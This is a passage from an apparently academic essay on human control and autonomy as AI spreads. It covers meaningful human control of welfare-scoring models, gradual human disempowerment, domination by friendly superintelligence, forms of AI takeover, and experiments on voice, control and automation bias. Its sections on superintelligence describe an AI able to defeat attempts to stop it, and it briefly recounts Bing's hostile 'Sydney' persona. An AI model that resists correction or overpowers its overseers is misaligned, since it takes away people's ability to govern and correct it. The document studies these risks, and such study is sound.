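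Buijsman and colleagues point out that not every loss of skill matters. A programmer who can no longer write certain code without help may be better at producing software overall. Losing one's judgement about whom to investigate is more serious. They suggest warning people when a case is unlike the ones the system learned from, and giving people their own tasks instead of asking them to correct the machine. In one study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined scans separately, and either could send a patient for more tests. This saved work and made cancer detection more reliable. The city investigating benefits claimants shouldn't copy this design exactly, because an extra test often helps a patient, while an extra investigation can leave a claimant without money for rent. The city might require both the official and the model to flag a case before anyone withholds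 money.

Skill and good values don't help people who are afraid to act on them. NarxCare, a system that estimates whether patients who ask for opioids are addicted, can count painkillers that a patient bought for a pet. A doctor who knows about the pet and wants to help the patient may still be afraid to prescribe, because doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk being labelled overprescribers and may even lose their licences. Buijsman and colleagues rightly attribute this problem to how institutions use the software. An official with excellent judgement would be in the same position if the department counted every cleared file against them.

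### People on the receiving end

Even if the official were fully autonomous, the claimant might not benefit, because an autonomous official can be harsh. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, observe that "in the loop" rarely refers to the people a system makes decisions about. Operators who control a system can protect these people from results the operators would consider mistakes, but can't be relied on to protect them from results the operators want.

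Better control may even make things worse for the claimant. A department whose software does exactly what managers ask has more power over her than one that keeps losing its files. If she can't contest what the department does, by Pettit's standard she becomes more dominated as its control improves.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling what. Self-control is good, and many people value it for its own sake, but controlling another adult is usually wrong. Nyholm thinks an AI system can sometimes be an extension of the agency of a person or an organisation, such as a hospital, and that keeping the system under control is then a kind of self-control.

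Nyholm is more uneasy about robots that look and act like people. He doubts robots will ever have minds like ours, so he doesn't think controlling them would wrong them. But he worries that wanting complete control over something so like a person symbolises wanting complete control over a person. Direct control can also be unsafe, since a passenger who could make a driverless car obey every order might tell it to stop in the middle of a motorway.

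Nyholm's distinction is hard to apply to the benefits city because the city exercises both kinds of control at once. When it controls its model, it exercises self-control, and through the same model it controls whether the claimant can pay her rent. The symbolism of humanoid robots seems a minor concern by comparison. Nyholm could say that his view already condemns controlling claimants. But a city can't pay benefits without deciding who is entitled to them, so it can only limit this power and let claimants challenge how officials use it.

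### Compliance, dignity and responsibility

People who want human control over weapons usually appeal to safety, precision, responsibility and dignity, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. The philosopher Linda Eggert has raised three problems for meaningful human control, concerning compliance, dignity and responsibility. Eggert was writing about weapons, but Wilson and colleagues recognise all three problems in health care, finance, cars and aviation.

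The argument from compliance is that human control makes systems obey the law. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* reports that some advocates think armies can't comply with the law of armed conflict without it. The law requires weapons to comply with principles such as distinguishing civilians from combatants, but it doesn't explicitly require human control. If a machine obeyed those principles better without human control, the argument from compliance would favour removing that control.

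Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replied in 2018 that robots of the time couldn't reliably tell civilians from civilians who seemed to be taking part in the fighting. That was a good reason to keep people involved, but it gets weaker as machines improve. Similarly, if software calculated benefits correctly more often than officials did, a city that cared only about paying the lawful amount should let the software do it. Anyone who still wanted an official to decide would need a different argument.

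Dignity may provide a reason for human control over AI systems. The Holy See, among others, has held that it is wrong to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. A milder objection is that statistical systems treat people as members of groups and not as individuals. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that everyone has to generalise, and that this is compatible with treating people as individuals if the information captures what matters about them in enough detail. Human officials can also generalise badly, for example by assuming that shift workers cheat.

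Their reply works well for decisions about benefits, where more detail about the claimant's wages would help. It works less well for killing, because someone who objects to a machine deciding who dies doesn't think better information would make it acceptable. But human control doesn't necessarily answer the objection either. If an official glances at a score and signs a letter, the claimant is treated with little more dignity than if the model had decided alone. It would be better if the official read the claimant's explanation and was willing to change the decision because of it.

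Nathan Wood argues that armies can permissibly use some weapons that select and attack targets with no human input at the time. His reason is that commanders can limit the operation and the permitted targets beforehand, which keeps it clear who is in control and responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could agree, provided the commanders understand the weapon well enough to choose sensible limits. Without that understanding, the limits may let an army blame someone for what the weapon does even though no one controls it.

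Baum and colleagues think the aim should be to close what they call a control gap, by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, rather than to find someone to blame. They hold that when something still goes wrong, whoever set the system's instructions must answer to the people affected, even if that person wasn't at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. The head of the department would then owe the claimant something she doesn't have now, an explanation of why her rent stopped, even if everyone had followed the rules. She could use it in an appeal, although she would still have to find the rent in the meantime.

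## Arguments about self-government when AI does most of society's work

The claimant in the benefits city lives on money that the city raises from people with jobs. If AI did most of the jobs, most residents would be in her position, depending on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society in this way even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its owner asked. Their argument goes roughly like this:

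1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. It happens partly because people steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
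5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. People could therefore lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

### Why it matters to be needed

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Shops reliably sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If machines did that work and the income went elsewhere, businesses would have less reason to serve the people who used to do it.

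Governments have also needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less, and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order to shoot.

The argument about culture is that ideas used to need people to spread them, so beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems can now spread ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile persona called Sydney. News stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could make other companies' models behave the same way. Sydney did little harm. This part of the argument seems the weakest, because many harmful beliefs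 have lasted for centuries with only people to spread them.

Working and paying taxes give people control because they can stop doing either, although neither involves making decisions as sitting on a citizens' panel does. A government listens to railway workers partly because the trains won't run without them. But people must also be able to organise safely. The labourers who built the pyramids couldn't, so being needed did them little good. Kulveit and colleagues think AI threatens both conditions, since employers could replace strikers with software and governments could use AI to predict and prevent protests.

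One objection is that many people have influence without being needed. Pensioners do well in most democracies, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. But pensioners live in countries that workers keep running, and Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes. We have no example of a democracy in which almost no citizen was needed. The historical evidence is enough reason to take the risk seriously, but not enough to estimate how likely it is.

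Elections are the other obvious safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article about liability for AI agents, argues that the remedies are political, because people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that people will keep their votes while real power moves to automated processes. The disagreement is about why officials obey election results. Votes could keep their force for a long time if officials obey out of habit and respect for the law, but if they obey because they fear strikes, unpaid taxes and disloyal soldiers, votes will lose force as those threats fade.

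### Why people might let it happen

Competition discourages companies and countries from keeping people involved. A company that insists on human review may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that does the same may fall behind its rivals. Work could also drift from human values while people are still involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working without AI, even if the teams' output reflects human values less well.

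People may not notice the danger while they are getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time, and wages rise at first but collapse before the last tasks are automated. Meanwhile, people have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes employers rely on AI even more.

Fixing one problem can worsen another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose the benefits city taxed AI companies and paid every household a generous income. Nobody would go hungry, but the city would have gained leverage over residents who no longer had any over it. This is a good reason not to treat a guaranteed income as a complete solution, although residents would be safer if they could enforce the payments in court than if the council could cut them every year.

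### Resistance and slow institutions

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to such scenarios because every feedback loop in them makes things worse and hardly anybody fights back. In reality, people form opinions about new technology and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies into groups whose livelihoods depend on it and groups that have lost work or autonomy to it. Conflict between these groups could start early, because people respond to what they expect AI to do. Jedlička calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity".

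Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict, beyond suggesting that governments with AI-equipped police could contain it. But Jedlička's examples of resistance don't make the paper's conclusion much less worrying. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while people are still needed, which is a reason to act early.

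Jedlička argues more convincingly that a single worldwide decline is unlikely because countries differ. The European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers and might absorb the shock better than the United States. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that hold back on AI could become poorer and weaker than those that don't. That could happen, but if even a few countries kept governing themselves, the loss of self-government would not be global or obviously permanent.

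Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society at a pace set by human and organisational change. They chart responses to AI on two axes, how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that limit its effects. Technological determinists expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, while defenders of existing institutions want AI to fit around those institutions. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform.

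If they are right, people will have more time to notice what they are losing. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require sudden change, and slow change may be harder to resist if no single step seems worth fighting. The bottlenecks also matter because many of them are people with a say, such as a regulator who can reject a drug or a union that can refuse new software, so removing a bottleneck can take away somebody's influence. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that good reforms save time without taking away anyone's influence. For example, the benefits city could use software to prepare appeals in a day instead of a month and still let a tribunal decide them.

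### An AI that gives people what they want

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would be unfree even if a superintelligent AI ran the economy and reliably gave them what they wanted. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that a kind owner's pets are still pets. A dog may roam the house freely, but only because its owner allows it.

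Sparrow bases this on Pettit's account of domination. A friendly AI might never interfere in people's lives, but it would have the power to, so people would have reason to please it, much as the claimant encloses polite notes with her forms. They would fail Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

Sparrow considers a version in which people make the decisions and the AI only carries them out. The AI would have to ask people what they wanted and explain what it did, and people would have to be able to stop it when its explanations didn't convince them. But people who write about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to stop it.

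Defenders of friendly AI can answer that people might keep what Pettit calls virtual control, stepping in only if results went wrong. This answer works if people can correct the AI without its permission, for example because they control the power stations it needs. It fails if they can correct the AI only because it lets them, since their control would then depend on its continued permission. Whether people could keep real control over something much more intelligent than they are is partly an engineering question, which Pettit's philosophy can't answer.

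Suppose engineers could guarantee that the AI would never have a goal that conflicted with human interests. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. Sparrow requires that the AI be unable to act against people, so a promise that it never will isn't enough. Sparrow also doubts that anyone could build in such a limit, and warns that a fixed idea of people's interests might stop matching what they want.

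This standard may be too strict. The army of any democracy could probably overthrow its government, and we don't usually conclude that soldiers dominate everyone else. Sparrow could reply that a coup requires thousands of soldiers to cooperate, and many would refuse. That seems right, but it suggests that a single superintelligence is dangerous partly because it could act without anyone's cooperation. A society with many AI systems, some of which would help people resist the others, might be less dangerous to freedom. People would still need a way to ensure that those systems kept helping them.

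The philosopher Morgan Luck argues in *Freedom, AI and God* (2025) that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. Luck writes in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* that the right kind of agent would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons. This may be a good argument that life under such an AI would be worth living, but it doesn't show that people would govern themselves, because the AI would decide which reasons were the right ones.

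An AI that always obeyed its owner would raise a different problem, because the owner could use it to rule everyone else. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition. A reader objected that dozens of rivals are developing AI, and that overwhelming military power didn't give the United States stable control of Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. The objection is reasonable, but the United States had to rely on soldiers and local officials in those countries, and an owner of superintelligent machines might not need either.

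### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach's power over the team, by contrast, is legitimate because the players consent to it and it is for their benefit. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

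These can occur separately. Sparrow's well-kept pets suffer domination without incapacitation. Bales also imagines people flourishing on Earth and running it themselves while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity would be disenfranchised, since it would have no say in most of what happened. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment. It doesn't seem to be a loss of autonomy, because people can govern themselves without governing the rest of the galaxy. But they would lose autonomy if the AI systems could interfere on Earth whenever doing so served the systems' goals.

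Bales also separates power over others from the power to do things. When one party gains power over another, the other loses power, but when a researcher discovers a cure for cancer, both the researcher and patients can do more. AI can therefore become more capable without making people weaker. Bales thinks AI systems would have the most reason to control people if they could overpower them but still needed their work or feared their resistance. Far stronger systems might leave people alone, unless their goals were so ambitious that they took the resources people need to live.

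Being useless to AI might protect people from systems that would otherwise control them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it exposes them to neglect. Bales is sceptical about AI takeover and calls the existing arguments for its key assumptions speculative. That scepticism doesn't count much against gradual disempowerment, which requires only that companies and governments keep choosing the cheaper option.

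### Prosperity without influence

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for situations like that of a hypothetical country where incomes have tripled, AI runs the companies and drafts the laws, and elections still take place but change very little. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

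On Raz's account, residents of this country could be highly autonomous. A woman who used to depend on irregular shifts would have many more good options, and nobody would be coercing her. Oshana would disagree if the woman couldn't prevent somebody from cutting off her income. Wolff would see little change, because hardly any existing state meets his standard.

If autonomy only requires outcomes to follow people's preferences, then whether people have it depends on what would happen if their preferences changed. Suppose residents came to want farmland where the data centres stand. If AI companies kept building anyway, the residents had previously got what they wanted only by luck. If the companies gave up the land, the residents had indirect control, though Pettit would still ask whether that control depended on the companies' goodwill.

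Endorsement accounts give mixed answers. A resident who spends her days with AI companions may have thought carefully about this life and accepted it. But if AI systems produced most of the stories and advice she grew up with, it would be hard to know whether she would accept how she came to want it. Kolodny's main concern would be whether a few people owned the AI, since equally powerless citizens would still be equals.

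The loss is clearest on Lovett and Zuehl's account, since almost nothing in this country would happen because its people jointly intended it. Like the subjects of Stilz's wise monarch, they might be authors only of the decision to hand over power. I think this is right about the people as a group.

Individual residents could meanwhile gain a great deal of control over how they spend their days. But this control would be insecure, because they could do little to defend the arrangement that provided it.

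### What would make the loss permanent

Handing work to AI doesn't by itself make a loss of influence permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They define disempowerment as permanent when no realistic way to restore people's influence remains, even if people stay alive and prosperous.

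Lost skills are one obstacle to restoring it. *Policy myopia* describes a chain in which institutions treat human deliberation as inefficient, delegate more, and let people's abilities fade until nobody can contest what the AI does. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that companies that cut junior jobs also cut off the supply of future experts. But people can relearn skills. If the benefits city had dismissed its investigators, it could train new ones within a few years, provided somebody still knew how to teach them and claimants could wait.

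Force is a more serious obstacle. If machines did the work of the police and the army, residents might be unable to take back control from whoever commanded the machines, even if they had relearned every skill. The case for irreversibility therefore depends more on Kulveit and colleagues' prediction about automated security forces than on their predictions about jobs.

People's usual safeguards might also fail together. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of governance have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Judges, journalists and voters all need to understand roughly what a government is doing before they can object to it. If an AI's decisions were too complicated for any of them, adding another court or election wouldn't help much. They could use other AI systems to check the decisions,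 but they would then need grounds for trusting those systems.

The loss of control could also last because nobody wanted to reverse it. This is the hardest case for endorsement accounts, since people who grew up without influence might not miss it and might sincerely approve of how they were raised. Their situation would still fail Pettit's test if they couldn't have regained control even if they had wanted to.

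Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing its revenues, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries could profit from evading them, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Disconnecting a system for a while, as Winner proposes, could at least show how far the process had gone. If the city in the benefits example did this every year, its officials would also stay in practice.

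## Experiments on having a say and having control

People who were slowly losing influence could object only if they noticed, which would require telling a real say from an apparent one. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this by letting them speak when it is too late to change anything.

In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported an experiment in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. An experimenter set each student a goal for a task. Some students could comment before the experimenter fixed the goal, some could comment afterwards, and some could not comment at all. The students then rated how fair the procedure was and how much control they had. All 179 students with complete data were men.

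| When students could comment | Fairness (out of 5) | Perceived control |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.43 | 1.68 |
| After the goal was fixed | 3.15 | 2.52 |
| Before the goal was fixed | 3.70 | 3.26 |

Students who spoke too late to influence the goal still gave fairness ratings 0.72 points higher than students nobody asked. For students who spoke in time, the difference was 1.27 points, so more than half of the gain in fairness ratings came with voice that couldn't affect the goal. The late speakers also felt more in control than the students nobody asked, although they had no more control over the goal.

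Lind, Kanfer and Earley then tested whether voice seemed fair only because it made people feel in control. When they adjusted for differences in perceived control, the effect of voice on perceived fairness shrank but didn't disappear. They concluded that people want to speak partly to affect the result and partly for other reasons, such as being treated as someone whose opinion counts.

They also warned that the finding could be abused. A council could renew the contract for its scoring model before holding a hearing for claimants, and still gain a better reputation for fairness than if it had held no hearing.

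### Why being heard seems fair

Some of the late speakers may have thought the goal could still change. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, cite earlier research in which people who spoke after a decision often believed it could still change. Such people would value the influence they mistakenly thought they had, whereas others might know they had none and still be glad to be asked. The 1990 ratings can't fully distinguish between these two groups.

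Hildreth and colleagues asked people about their hopes before they knew the result of a contest. They gave 129 students five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box and said the more creative half would each win $5. Some students then explained in writing why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenter told the others that participants normally did this, but that they would write about their hometowns instead.

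Students who argued their case were more confident of winning. But only half of any group could win, and the experimenter picked the winners at random. Nobody graded the lists.

These students also rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 out of 8 compared with 6.48. But hope doesn't seem to explain this, because students who expected to win were hardly more likely than others to think the procedure fair. Hildreth and colleagues write in their summary that raised hopes account for part of the effect on fairness, but they found no significant sign of this in either experiment.

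The second experiment, with 355 participants, measured how respected people felt. It also included a group who wrote about their hometowns and were never told that anyone could argue their case. Feeling respected helped to explain why people with voice thought the procedure fairer than people whom the experimenter had openly refused did. It didn't explain the smaller difference between people with voice and people who never knew that voice was possible. Some of the apparent benefit of voice may therefore come from avoiding the insult of being refused it.

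This fits Kolodny's view that people care about not being anyone's inferior. But the participants felt respected by an experimenter who was going to ignore what they wrote. If respect means taking people's reasons seriously, they were mistaken about being respected, as well as about their chances.

Other studies disagree about how much control matters. Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983), in *Decision Control and Process Control Effect on Procedural Fairness Judgements*, put 119 students into apparent disputes and varied how much they could influence what the hearing covered. Students thought the procedure fairer when they had more of this influence, whether or not the decision was binding. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment*, a survey of 157 production workers about budgeting, found that voice was linked to fairness through a sense of control,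 and did not confirm that self-expression mattered separately. Surveys are worse than experiments at identifying causes, but these workers had to work under the budgets, while the students had only $5 at stake. It seems plausible that people care more about influence when the stakes are higher.

People may not need to speak in order to see a procedure as fair. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 students, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but using it didn't. This resembles Pettit's virtual control, which people rarely use. However, someone who never speaks up won't find out whether speaking would work.

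### When speaking makes people angrier

Having a say can also make people feel worse, which researchers call the frustration effect. Robert Folger, a psychologist whose experiments in the 1970s helped start this research, found that people who had spoken up and still got a bad result sometimes felt worse than people who had no chance to speak. This was especially likely when they learned that others also thought the result unfair.

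The frustration effect doesn't appear reliably. Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996), in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness*, reviewed the conflicting findings and concluded that some of the negative results came from a confounded design that changed something else along with voice. Hildreth and colleagues found that people who lost their contest were less pleased than those who won, but that voice didn't make losing significantly worse.

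A single contest with a small prize is a weak test, though. The claimant in the benefits city may explain her irregular shifts on the form every month and still lose her rent. By the fourth month, she has good evidence that nobody reads her explanations, evidence that the students could not get in a half-hour experiment.

Frustration is the more useful reaction for people trying to protect their autonomy, because it means they have noticed that they have less say than they were offered. If complaints rose after an office introduced a comment box, the box might have given people a clearer view of their position. The office would have to check whether its decisions had improved if complaints fell instead.

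### What people will pay for control

People give up nothing when they give a rating, so economists have tried to measure how much money they will give up to keep control. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose between a bet that paid $20 if they answered a quiz question correctly and one that paid $20 if a partner answered a different question correctly.

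People might bet on themselves because they overestimate their own ability. To allow for this, Owens and colleagues first showed participants each question for 15 seconds and asked how likely they and their partner each were to get it right. Participants saw these estimates again when they chose whom to bet on. Someone who gave herself a 60% chance and her partner a 64% chance would expect to earn 80 cents less (4% of $20) by betting on herself.

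Based on their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of what they expected to earn from the bets.

Participants varied widely around this average. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) reported that the most common premium was zero. Just over a quarter of participants would pay something for control, and some would pay to avoid it. The premium may be larger outside the laboratory, because these participants saw their own estimates on the screen when they chose, and few people like to make a choice that their own estimates show to be a bad one. Another group, who saw only the questions when they chose, bet on themselves more often.

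Participants chose the bet themselves in either case. The bets differed in whether the money would depend on their own answer or somebody else's. The control premium is therefore close to what Cohen meant when he distinguished getting a result from bringing it about oneself.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people value the right to make a decision for its own sake. People may also keep this right because they expect to decide better, or more in their own interest, than someone else would. To separate these motives, the researchers first found the point at which each participant was willing to hand a decision over. They then offered the participant two lotteries that involved no decision, one with the same prizes and odds as keeping the decision and the other with the same prizes and odds as giving it away. If people cared only about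 the money, they should have valued the lotteries equally. Most placed a lower value on the lottery that matched keeping the decision, which means they had been accepting worse odds to decide for themselves.

People's reasons for valuing control matter to philosophers. Pettit would expect people to want independence from other people's wills. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that tried to separate this motive from desires for power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* reports that other experimenters have found that people dislike having others affect their pay, so the evidence on independence is mixed.

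Even a clear result against independence wouldn't refute Pettit. A stranger at another computer who decides one payoff has no lasting power over anybody, and participants don't have to please the stranger the way the claimant has to please the official. To test Pettit's view, an experiment would need to let one person punish another for rudeness over many rounds, and then measure how much the second person would pay to get away from the first.

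The price people will pay for control also can't establish whether autonomy requires it. If most participants had paid nothing, Oshana could still say that the contented slave lacks autonomy, and if they had paid half their earnings, critics of her account could say that people overvalue control. The premium is evidence against the assumption that people want only good results and will happily give up decisions to whoever gets them.

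### Voting for a rule or having it imposed

People might also behave differently under a rule they helped to choose. This is hard to test because groups that choose a rule probably like it more to begin with. If a city's claimants voted for stricter reporting and then reported their income more carefully, the vote might have made them more careful, or they might have been careful already.

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports an experiment in which 276 students at Brown University, in groups of four, played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if both cooperate. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who didn't got 40 each. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 and the other got 60. By the tenth round, only about 7% of choices were cooperative.

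The groups then voted on whether to fine anyone who took advantage of a cooperating partner. The fine lowered the 60 points to 48, which made cooperating the better response to a partner who cooperated. After the vote, a computer decided at random whether to count the votes or ignore them. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. Everyone learned whether there was a fine and whether the vote had decided it.

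Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and now faced the same fine. These are the shares who cooperated in the next round:

| How the person voted | The group's vote brought in the fine | The computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated much more when the group had voted for it. Opponents at first behaved the same whether or not the fine came from a vote. In some later rounds they also cooperated more when it did, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

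Supporters may have cooperated more after a successful vote because they learned from it that others in the group also wanted to cooperate. To check, Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions in which the computer usually imposed the fine but gave players some information about the vote. Among supporters who knew that at least two people in their group had voted for the fine, 62.5% cooperated, far below 82%. By this estimate, information accounted for only about a fifth of the effect.

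That is consistent with the idea that people feel more committed to rules they helped to make, as Lovett and Zuehl might expect of joint authors. But trust could also explain it. Even with the fine, cooperating pays only if one's partner is more than about 94% likely to cooperate, so players need a reason to trust each other. Having just chosen the rule together may give them one, even if none of them cares about self-government.

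Later results give this explanation some support. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the original finding with a new method but found no such effect in an experiment where people worked at a task for pay that didn't depend on anyone else's effort. Kamei (2023), in *Free riding democracy and sacrifice in the workplace*, likewise notes that voting may have little effect by itself on this kind of work. But Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran, in *Disincentives from Redistribution*, found that a tax on earnings discouraged work much less when people had voted for it than when it was imposed on them. They think a vote makes the tax more legitimate. Voting seems to change behaviour in some settings, but nobody has shown exactly which ones.

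When a group in the original experiment split two against two, the computer broke the tie at random. It told the players that their votes had counted, but not that it had broken a tie. Six of the 18 groups whose votes brought in the fine were tied. Members of those groups had some influence, since one more vote for the fine would have settled the matter, but not full control, because a random draw made the final choice.

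Each voter in a group of four also has far more influence over the result than a voter in a city does. Dal Bó and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their results extend to a state or nation. The claimant may be more instructive than the average voter, because she would have voted against the scoring model and lost. The students most like her opposed the fine, and knowing that it had been introduced by a vote did not immediately change their behavior.

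### Software that people can adjust

Software designers can easily give people a little control, or the appearance of it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid people to forecast students' test scores, using either their own judgement or a statistical model that usually forecast better but made mistakes. People resisted the model's forecasts unless they could have some small effect on the result, as *Don't patronize me!* also recounts. They were about as willing to use the model when they could move each forecast by only two percentile points as when they could move it by ten.

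This is partly good news, because people who accepted the adjustable model made better forecasts than they would have made alone. But it means that willingness to use a system reveals little about how much control its users have. The benefits city could let officials raise or lower any score by two points. They might like the model better, and the same households would nearly always end up among the 200 that the city investigates. (Whether officials with real power to overrule a score use it to catch errors is a separate matter, which other experiments have tested.)

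People can like having a control even when it doesn't do what they think it does. In *The Illusion of Control*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people settings for a social media feed. Some settings worked and others had random effects. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random.

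The self-blame is more worrying than the satisfaction, because someone who thinks she chose the wrong setting will keep adjusting it and has no reason to complain to the company. Folger's frustrated participants knew whom to be angry with. A benefits office could produce the same self-blame with an online form that let claimants "update their risk profile" but had no connection to the model. A claimant might fill it in, lose her rent money and decide that she had filled it in badly.

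Owens and colleagues distinguish the control premium, a preference for control, from the illusion of control, a mistaken belief that the psychologist Ellen Langer described in 1975. Placebo settings probably depend on both. People want some control, and users of a feed cannot easily check whether they have it because they don't see the posts that would have appeared under other settings.

Appeals are harder to fake, since an appeal either overturns a decision or doesn't. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about an algorithm that decided on loans. People thought the procedure was fairer if applicants could contest the decision, but the study found no evidence that adding human oversight made a difference. That would be a problem for governments that hope to reassure people by having an official oversee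 the algorithm. But the participants were judging a scenario, so they were rating the promise of an appeal without knowing how long it would take or how often applicants won.

These experiments used simple models and settings. A current AI system could ask the claimant about her shifts, summarise her worries accurately and thank her for explaining. If four minutes of writing for an experimenter can make students feel respected, a patient conversation could well make her feel more so, whether or not anything she said reached the person deciding.

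### Feeling in control and being in control

People in these experiments wanted more than good results. Many gave up money to rely on themselves, and people thought procedures were fairer when they could speak. This lends some support to the view that having a say in decisions matters to people even when they can't make the decisions themselves. But people got much of the same satisfaction from a say that changed nothing, so a city that measured only satisfaction would have little reason to let residents influence its decisions.

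People can also have control without feeling that they do. Even if voters could together make the council drop the scoring model, most might never think about it, and they would say in a survey that they felt powerless. People may also not feel Pettit's virtual control, since they notice it mainly when they have to use it.

People also rarely see what would have happened if they had wanted something else. The late speakers in the 1990 experiment couldn't compare their goal with the one they would have received if they had argued for the opposite, so they had to guess when asked how much control they felt they had.

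An experimenter can make that comparison for them. The city could randomly split claimants into two groups, and have officials read the first group's explanations before deciding whether to withhold payment and the second group's just afterwards. If both groups felt equally in control, but officials withheld payment less often from the first, we could tell who had influence only by looking at the decisions. If both groups lost their rent money equally often, the explanations probably weren't influencing the officials, however much claimants liked being asked for them.

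## Experiments and records on people who review AI decisions

Suppose the city gave two groups of officials copies of the same 100 files, with a high score on every file for one group and a low score on every file for the other. If both groups made the same decisions, the officials would be judging the claims for themselves. If the group shown high scores opened far more investigations, the scores would be determining much of the outcome, even though an official signed every decision.

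Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount the evidence against it. Psychologists studied it in aviation and similar settings long before modern AI. It leads to errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The official makes the first kind of error by withholding an honest claimant's rent because her score is high, and the second by overlooking a mistake in a file that the model didn't flag.

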